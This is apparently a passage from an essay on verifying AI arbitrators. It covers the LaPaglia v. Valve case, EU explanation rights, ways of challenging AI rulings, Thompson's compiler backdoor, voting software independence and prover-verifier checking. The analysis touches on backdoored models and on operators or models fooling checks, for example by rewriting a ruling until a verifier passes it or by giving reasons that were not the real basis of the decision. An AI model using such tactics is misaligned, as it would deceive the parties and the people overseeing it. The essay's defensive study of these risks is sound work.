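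Invented references are strong evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of who made the decision. The arbitrator might have decided first and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. And if an arbitrator let a better model decide everything, and its citations were genuine, the losing side could not discover this by checking them.

### A suspicion without a record

Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes LaPaglia v. Valve as the first court case over whether AI-assisted drafting can invalidate an award. John LaPaglia claimed that Valve had used the market power of its online computer game shop to overcharge him by $3,266.72. A human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association ruled against him in January 2025.

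His lawyer set out the grounds for suspicion in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025). During breaks in the hearing, the arbitrator had mentioned that he used ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club, and that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, yet he issued the 29-page award 15 days after the last written argument, with Christmas in between. The award also stated facts that nobody had put in evidence, such as that the gaming platform Roblox was succeeding with horror elements. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the paragraph about Roblox, and ChatGPT answered that it was probably AI.

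That last item is close to worthless as evidence because ChatGPT had no record of who wrote the paragraph. Its answer could rest only on style, and people write awkward, repetitive paragraphs too. If it gave the same answer for 90 percent of AI-written paragraphs and 60 percent of human ones, its answer would multiply the odds that AI wrote this one by only 1.5. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, calls the claim "iffy" partly for this reason. It also quotes Valve's reply that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own counsel in the arbitration over citations fabricated by AI.

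The unsourced facts were better evidence because the arbitrator had relied on something the parties had no chance to dispute. That complaint holds whether he got the facts from a chatbot or a person. It is stronger than the lawyer's objection that Roblox has no horror elements. Roblox does host horror games, so the disputed sentence may well have been true.

No court has decided whether he used AI. The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* in December 2025 because federal courts can hear such a dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages, and the judge refused to count the legal fees he hoped to recover. Valve reported that a Washington state court had confirmed the award in June. The homeowner's $10,000 would also fall short of the threshold,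 so she would probably have to go to a state court.

A record of the arbitrator's drafts would have answered the question in both of these cases, but neither losing side had one. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Ethical Review Committees and the Future of Responsible AI* proposes that independent committees of arbitrators, computer scientists and lawyers examine how an arbitrator used AI. A committee could review a draft award within 7 to 14 days, and a different panel could later advise a court. The article acknowledges that this depends on arbitrators disclosing their use of AI, which most arbitration rules don't require. The committee would send its findings on a draft to the arbitrator, who could withhold them from the parties. This review might improve some awards, but it wouldn't help a party whose arbitrator ignored the committee's advice.

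### What European law adds

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals some of the six parts. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person may ask for human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. But that intervention comes from the organisation responsible for the decision, which here would probably be the operator. The article doesn't require an independent reviewer or specify what should happen if she is right.

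Having a human sign every ruling may not exempt an operator from Article 22 if the human hardly reads the rulings. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a computed credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to an AI's draft award, but the court hasn't ruled on arbitration.

Article 15 lets people obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as poor. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure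 and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. The homeowner could test that kind of answer by having her case rerun.

The Court of Justice also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. In Houston, SAS could keep its secrets from everyone, and the district lost the use of the scores. Under the European approach, a judge may see the secrets and the company may keep using its system.

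The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation in Article 86. It covers only decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain systems the Act classifies as high-risk. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she may ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that a human made with an AI's help. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main duties for these systems, including logging, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading it may apply already, but the homeowner can't safely rely on it before December 2027.

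Delay could defeat these rights in practice. The GDPR gives an organisation one month to answer a request, and two more if the request is complex. Parties in Quebec have three months to ask a court to set an award aside, and the US Federal Arbitration Act sets a similar limit. Even with full access to the award and a law library, the Canadian care home filed its application only a few days before the deadline. An operator that took the full three months to answer the homeowner could leave her no time to use what she learned.

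### The homeowner's challenge

The homeowner's ruling arrives in July. It relies on the firm's invoice and barely mentions her photographs. She should start with the free checks, comparing the commitments in the ruling with the ones in the newspaper, and the hashes in the log with her receipts. Then she should ask for a replay with the agreed seed, and after that for a reviewer to read the instructions.

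What she can achieve depends on which of these checks turns something up.

| What she finds | Ground it supports | Fitting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| She has a receipt for photographs that never reached the model | She had no chance to present her case | A new ruling on the complete file |
| An exact replay gives a different ruling | The operator didn't follow the agreed procedure | The replayed ruling replaces the old one |
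| The ruling quotes a contract clause that doesn't exist | The reasons are unsound, if the clause mattered | A reviewer decides the point again |
| The instructions contain the invoice rule | The operator applied norms that it hadn't published | The operator drops the rule, and someone reviews every case decided under it |
| The operator earns $500,000 a year from the firm and didn't tell her | Apparent bias | Another arbiter hears the case |
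| Changing the firm's name changes the result in one pair of runs | None yet, since it could be chance | A larger test by the independent body |
| She thinks the model misjudged a clear photograph | None in most courts | A human reviewer, if the contract provides one |

The last row will disappoint her most, because it is probably the most common complaint. Courts leave the merits to the arbiter, so she has to accept an honest mistake unless the contract allows an appeal on the evidence.

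She also can't use the Canadian argument, because she never chose a human whose job the AI took over. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* points out that parties who agree to an AI arbitrator will have very little room to attack its awards on this ground. Exceptions include France and the United Arab Emirates, where the law requires a human arbitrator, according to Er, Smiley and colleagues (2025) in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*. That requirement might get her out of one ruling, but only because it bars any AI arbiter from deciding her case there.

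However, her consent to an AI arbiter can also help her if the contract describes the procedure exactly. Suppose it requires the version committed on 1 March, a seed drawn after the file closes, and a single run with that seed. An operator that uses another version or picks its own seed has then broken the agreed procedure, which courts recognise as a ground for contesting a ruling. If the contract states only that "an AI system will decide", the operator can swap the model and claim to have done what she agreed to. The arbitration clause itself should therefore contain the technical promises.

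She would still have to show that the breach mattered. In the Canadian case, the judge could only estimate whether the arbitrator would have changed his mind. With software, a reviewer can test this by rerunning the case. Suppose the operator used the April version by mistake instead of the March one, and the reviewer runs the case 101 times under each. If the homeowner wins 12 runs under the April version and 13 under the March version, the mistake made no practical difference. If she wins 12 and 58 respectively, she probably lost because of the mistake. The operator should be allowed to use the same argument in its own defence, as long as someone else does the runs.

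A three-month time limit may be long enough to discover missing photographs, but not a biased rule. If the operator reveals its instructions only when it retires a version, the homeowner may first see the invoice rule a year after she lost. The limit should run from the day she could have discovered the fault, with a final cutoff of perhaps two years so that the firm isn't left waiting indefinitely. The operator would have to be able to replay the case until that cutoff.

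### When a challenge is worth its cost

Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer finds a fault, *r* the chance that the homeowner wins once it is corrected, *B* the money at stake and *C* the cost of the challenge. If she cares only about money, she should challenge when

*q* · *r* · *B* > *C*

If she holds a receipt for photographs that are missing from the log, *q* might be 95 percent. If she would win 60 percent of runs with the photographs included, the challenge is worth 0.95 × 0.6 × $10,000, or $5,700. That justifies several days of work and an engineer's report, but not a lawyer who charges $8,000 to go to court.

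If she has only a feeling that something was wrong, *q* might be 2 percent. Even if she would win 70 percent of honest runs, the challenge is worth $140. She shouldn't hire an expert, but she should ask for a replay if it is free. The replay may turn a 2 percent suspicion into near certainty, which would make the expensive steps worthwhile.

This calculation leaves out the benefit to other people. If she exposes the invoice rule, all the firm's later customers benefit, but she can recover only her own $10,000. Parties who look after their own interests will therefore challenge too few rulings.

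### Who does the work

A right to challenge also makes the wronged party, who usually has the least time, money and knowledge, responsible for policing the operator. The firm can use the same right more effectively. Suppose it loses 30 of its 200 cases a year and challenges every loss, while only one in ten of the 170 losing customers does so. If a fifth of challenges succeed, the firm gets six rulings overturned and its customers get about three. An appeal system that treats both sides identically could therefore leave customers worse off than having no appeals.

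Free replay reduces the problem, especially if the independent body replays every ruling without being asked and tells both sides the result. But replay would catch only faults in the computation. For other faults, the operator could pay for one human review per customer, while the firm pays for its own. The firm would rightly object that this is unequal, but it has 200 chances a year to learn how reviews work.

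The rules could also reverse the burden of proof, so that the operator has to show that it followed the procedure. A gap in the log would then count against the operator. If the homeowner had the burden instead, she would lose because of the gap, and the operator would gain from keeping bad records. The Houston decision comes close to this reversal, because the teachers' inability to check their scores counted against the district. The reversal should cover only the procedure, because whether the roof leaks is a matter between the homeowner and the firm, and a missing log entry is not evidence for either side.

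Even so, a dishonest operator could exploit a reversed burden. If a lost record cancels a ruling, the operator can delete the records of the 30 cases that the firm lost, claim they went missing, and give the firm a second chance in each. The independent body would prevent this by keeping its own copy of every record. If a record disappears anyway, a customer who had won should be able to keep her ruling, or the operator should pay her what the ruling was worth.

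Collective challenges help most with faults that affect many people. Suppose the invoice rule decided 34 of the 170 cases that customers lost. A customer who doesn't know whether hers was one of them has a 20 percent chance of recovering $10,000, so a challenge is worth $2,000 to her. If lawyers and a statistician cost $30,000, no customer would bring a challenge alone, but any group of more than 15 could expect to recover more than it spent. The Houston union had over 6,100 members, so the $237,000 in legal costs came to about $39 each.

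Firms know this, and many forbid it in their contracts. Valve's agreement with its customers ruled out combining cases without everyone's consent. In LaPaglia's case, though, the customer relied on that clause. The arbitrator had heard his claim together with those of 22 others, and LaPaglia complained that a separate claim of his, about a defective game, was overlooked and never decided. A group of homeowners could avoid this problem by challenging only what their cases have in common. One reviewer would decide for all of them whether the operator may use the invoice rule. If not, the arbiter would decide each case again without the rule, using that homeowner's own photographs.

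## Whether checking can replace trust

Suppose the homeowner's contract gives her every kind of check. She can compare hashes, have her case replayed, inspect the log and challenge the ruling. Why should any of this make her accept a decision that costs her $10,000? The case for checkable arbiters depends on four premises:

1. A party has reason to accept a ruling only if she has evidence that the arbiter was impartial.
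2. The operator's word is weak evidence when the operator gains from one side.
3. Checks supply evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's word.
4. Parties can use the checks.

If all four are true, checkable arbiters deserve an acceptance that other arbiters don't.

### Evidence without proof

The first premise is false if "evidence" means proof. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that people need trust because no guarantee is complete. Auditors examine accounts, but somebody has to trust the auditors. A homeowner who accepted only proven rulings would have to reject nearly every ruling by a human judge.

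She may also have reasons to accept a ruling that are unrelated to impartiality. She agreed to arbitration, the dispute has to end some time, and another year of it might cost more than $10,000. These are reasons to pay the firm, but they don't show that the arbiter treated her fairly. The premise is more plausible as a claim about what she should believe.

In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation helps people decide whom to trust. The firm's $500,000 a year bears on the operator's motivation. A perfect replay bears on the operator's honesty, but not on the model's competence at reading photographs. So even with conclusive evidence of impartiality, the homeowner would still need evidence that the model is competent.

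The second premise holds up better. Suppose that nine operators in ten are honest. A dishonest operator would claim to be impartial just as an honest one would, so the claim leaves her estimate at 90 percent. Now suppose there is a check that 99 percent of honest operators pass and only 10 percent of dishonest ones. If her operator passes, the probability that it is honest becomes

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99

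The firm's money should make her start below 90 percent. The operator's word is stronger evidence if it makes a specific claim that a replay can disprove, such as "we ran version 7 with this seed and got this ruling", rather than one nobody can disprove, such as "we treat everyone fairly".

### When disclosure misleads

O'Neill doubts that more openness produces more trust. It can overwhelm people with information they can't assess, and people may write evasively if they know that everything they write will become public. An operator could publish the invoice rule somewhere in 4,000 pages of logs and test results. A human reviewer who expects the firm to read her notes might leave out that the model ignored the photographs. In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, Metzen distinguishes between disclosing information, making it accessible to the public,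 and adding ways to criticise it, and argues that each can backfire. The operator would have disclosed the invoice rule without making it accessible or adding ways to criticise it.

O'Neill also points out that, according to polls, public trust fell while institutions became more accountable. This is weak evidence that accountability does harm, because scandals could have caused both. She herself argues that polls are a poor guide to whom people trust, since many who tell pollsters they distrust the police still call them when in trouble.

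But O'Neill does want people to be able to check claims, using information that they can trace to its source and assess for themselves. She thinks deception, not secrecy, undermines trust. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs fit this view well, because they make some kinds of deception harder while letting the operator keep its secrets. A signed receipt for the photographs also meets her standard, since the homeowner can compare it with the log in a minute. A 19-megabyte proof meets it only if the homeowner has good reason to trust the program that reads it.

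### The trap in the compiler

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed how hard it is to justify trust in a program. His lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) is about compilers, which translate the source code that people write into the machine code that computers run. Thompson described how to plant a trap in one:

1. Change the compiler so that, when it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code will notice this.
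2. A compiler is itself a program, and often translates its own next version. So add a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new version.
3. Compile this once, install the result, and delete both changes from the source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but every new version of the compiler still contains the trap. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that someone could plant such a trap at a lower level, even in a chip's built-in instructions, where it would be harder to find.

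This is a problem for the third premise. The homeowner's expert replays her case using a compiler and a chip that the expert has never examined. A backdoor in either could make the hash program report a match whenever it reads the operator's files. Even with sound tools, a check covers only what somebody specified, and a person has to judge whether that was the right thing to specify. The model's training is another weak point, because hidden flaws in trained models can be provably hard to detect, according to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

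However, the premise requires only that the evidence not depend on the *operator's* word. The people who wrote the compiler don't know the homeowner, and the chip's manufacturer doesn't profit when a roofer wins. To deceive her through the compiler or the chip, the operator would have to corrupt tools that millions of people use.

Using different tools can make it harder for a trap to escape detection. David Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) applies this idea to Thompson's trap. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no trap and always gives the same output for the same input, the final result should match it bit for bit. A trap would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained a matching one.

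Exact replay of an ordinary language model can't make full use of this method, because a trap in the chip or software that both runs share would affect both. With a whole-number model, a checker could replay the case on another manufacturer's chip using independently written software.

### Verifying the result instead of the machine

Election experts faced a similar problem with voting machines, whose software is too complex for anyone to prove free of faults. To get around this, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, because if it records the wrong vote, there is nothing to compare the record with. A system that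 scans paper ballots passes, because officials can count the paper by hand and catch a corrupt scanner without reading its code.

In a later paper of the same name, Rivest (2008) gives the maxim "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He also suggests asking, as a thought experiment, whether someone who could secretly replace any of the software could change the result without fear of detection.

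Replaying an AI arbiter's case on another machine will expose tampering with the program on the operator's machine, because the two rulings will differ. But if someone altered the weights before the operator committed to them, the replay will repeat the fault. Paper ballots have a correct count whatever the scanner reports, but an arbiter's ruling has no such independent standard if the contract defines the correct ruling as whatever the committed model produces.

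The case file is the closest thing to a paper ballot. A human reviewer with the contract, the invoice and the photographs can decide the dispute without the model. Rivest calls a voting system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct a wrong result without rerunning the election. Similarly, the reviewer can correct a ruling without asking the parties to file again if the operator kept all the evidence.

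Careful people may disagree about the same case file, whereas they should agree on a count of the same ballots. In *A Declaration of Software Independence*, Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out that the original definition of software independence, read literally, doesn't penalise false alarms, so even a system that rejects every result would satisfy it. Suppose a reviewer honestly disagrees with 15 percent of an arbiter's sound rulings, and a hidden flaw decides 1 percent of cases. In 200 cases, she would disagree with about 30 sound rulings and two flawed ones. She could correct the flawed rulings, but her disagreement would be poor evidence that anyone had tampered with the model. If she reviewed every case, she would in effect be the arbiter, with the AI as her assistant.

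Rivest's definition also leaves out anything that influences voters before they choose, such as showing one candidate's name in brighter letters. An arbiter's operator could similarly design an upload page that asks for invoices in large type and mentions photographs at the bottom. If someone then left out their photographs, every later check would still confirm that the arbiter had correctly decided the incomplete file.

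### People who can check but don't

Jamroga and colleagues distinguish between a system that people *can* verify and an election that somebody *has* verified. The fourth premise does not clearly separate the two, and voting research shows why the distinction matters.

Some American voters choose candidates on a screen, and the machine then prints a paper ballot for them to review. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether 241 people in a realistic polling place would notice when the machine printed the wrong choice. MIT Technology Review's *New secure voting machines are still vulnerable because of voters* reports that only 40 percent reviewed their printouts and that participants missed over 93 percent of the errors. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*,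 found that voters can mostly check their ballots accurately but usually don't.

Technical experts can neglect checks too. Cloudflare, a company that runs much of the internet's infrastructure, can read the same public certificate logs that let Google catch Thawte. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare reports that another organisation issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025, and that Cloudflare learned of them from other people.

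A few careful parties can still protect the rest. If each wronged customer has a 7 percent chance of noticing, an operator that cheats 50 of them has about a 97 percent chance of being noticed by at least one. But if it cheats only the homeowner, the chance is 7 percent. Whoever notices must also be able to prove it. A signed receipt lets a homeowner show that the operator received her photographs, but a voter has no easy way to prove that a wrong printout wasn't caused by her pressing the wrong name.

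A party who inspects an arbiter may not understand what she sees. *Seeing without knowing*, by Ananny and Crawford, gives the example of Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. The engineers had complete access to the system and still couldn't say exactly where the fault lay. Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency leaves the hard work to individuals, and that exposing misconduct achieves little if the organisation responsible is immune to shame. They recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions around the code as well as the code itself. Inspecting an arbiter's weights, for example, wouldn't reveal that the firm pays its operator $500,000 a year.

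They do think people can learn about complex systems by interacting with them. The homeowner might learn a lot from a rerun in which an engineer's report changed the outcome, even if they understand nothing about the weights.

### Letting someone else check

*Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience that understands it. Instead of being that audience herself, the homeowner could hire an expert, join a consumer association, or give her receipts and the operator's log to her own AI agent.

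The homeowner would then depend on whoever checks for her. As O'Neill points out, relying on an adviser already means trusting the adviser. The expert may hope for work from the operator, and the association may prefer cases that bring publicity. The agent may be cheap and able to work nonstop, but she probably can't tell whether it checks well. It may also run on the same model as the arbiter.

It could matter a great deal whether a checker shares a model with the system it checks. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a prover model to solve school mathematics problems and a verifier model to judge the solutions. In some rounds the prover had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, so the verifier had to learn to resist such arguments. This worked with a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, but training became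 unstable when the verifier was much smaller than that. Training also went badly with large verifiers. The researchers suspect this is because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings.

So the homeowner should probably choose an agent from a different developer. Even then, the operator could buy the same agent and rewrite a bad ruling until the agent found nothing wrong with it. This works against an agent that judges whether the reasons are convincing, but not against one that compares hashes, because no wording will make two different files match.

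Delegation still improves her position, because she can choose her delegate but has no say in which operator the firm favours. For mechanical checks, she also doesn't have to trust a report of a fault. If her delegate finds that the log omits a photograph for which she has a receipt, anyone can confirm it. She has to trust the delegate only when it reports no faults, and she can reduce that risk by asking a second delegate that is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

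With these repairs, the four premises support a weaker conclusion. If two arbiters are equally competent, the homeowner has more reason to accept a ruling from the checkable one, provided someone she has reason to trust has done the checking. But making an arbiter checkable might make it less competent.

### A fixed tariff or a reasoned ruling

The easiest arbiter to check would be a fixed rule, which wouldn't need AI. Suppose the contract said that a customer who reports a leak within 30 days and supplies an engineer's report keeps the last instalment, and everyone else pays in full. The homeowner could check the result in a minute, but the rule would ignore her photographs and the weather.

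Suppose the tariff gives the wrong result in 50 of the firm's 200 cases, while an honest arbiter that weighs all the evidence is wrong in 20. A dishonest operator would have to turn 30 correct rulings into wrong ones before the tariff became as accurate. That suggests accepting some risk of cheating to get better judgement. But all 30 of those errors would hurt customers, and none of the victims could have predicted them. A customer who knows the tariff can order an engineer's report in time. For a $300 dispute about a gutter, I expect many people would prefer the tariff.

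Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* explains how a demand for public reasons can push experts towards crude rules like this tariff. Experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't follow. If they must justify everything to the public, they may invent simpler reasons, which was O'Neill's worry, or do only what they can easily defend, which Nguyen thinks is worse. His example is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities mainly on how little they spent on overheads. Donors found the measure easy to understand, so charities cut staff until some could no longer work well.

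An operator could respond to bias tests and replay in the same way. The invoice rule passes both exact replay and name swaps, so an arbiter that used it would rank first if those were the only two measures.

But Nguyen's argument applies more to some checks than to others. Commitments, receipts and replay don't require anyone to explain a decision, and they work as well for a model with 400 billion weights as for a tariff. The pressure towards crude rules comes from checks on the arbiter's reasons. Nguyen distinguishes openness towards the public from openness towards other experts, which is less intrusive. An arbiter could give its full reasoning about roof membranes to a reviewing engineer and a shorter account to the homeowner.

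Training a language model to give reasons that are easy to check can make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model Kirchner and colleagues trained to be both correct and easy to check got 60 percent of problems right, compared with 80 percent for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the answer. In their own tests, the solver alone scored 57.0 percent and the pair 56.9 percent, while a single model trained to do both scored 22.3 percent. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

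The division of work suits mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found the answer. It is riskier for a ruling, because the second model has to preserve only the verdict. If the first model favoured the firm because of its name, the second could write a clear, checkable argument about the photographs, even though that argument played no part in the decision. To test the stated reasons, a reviewer would have to rerun the first model on the case with and without the photographs.
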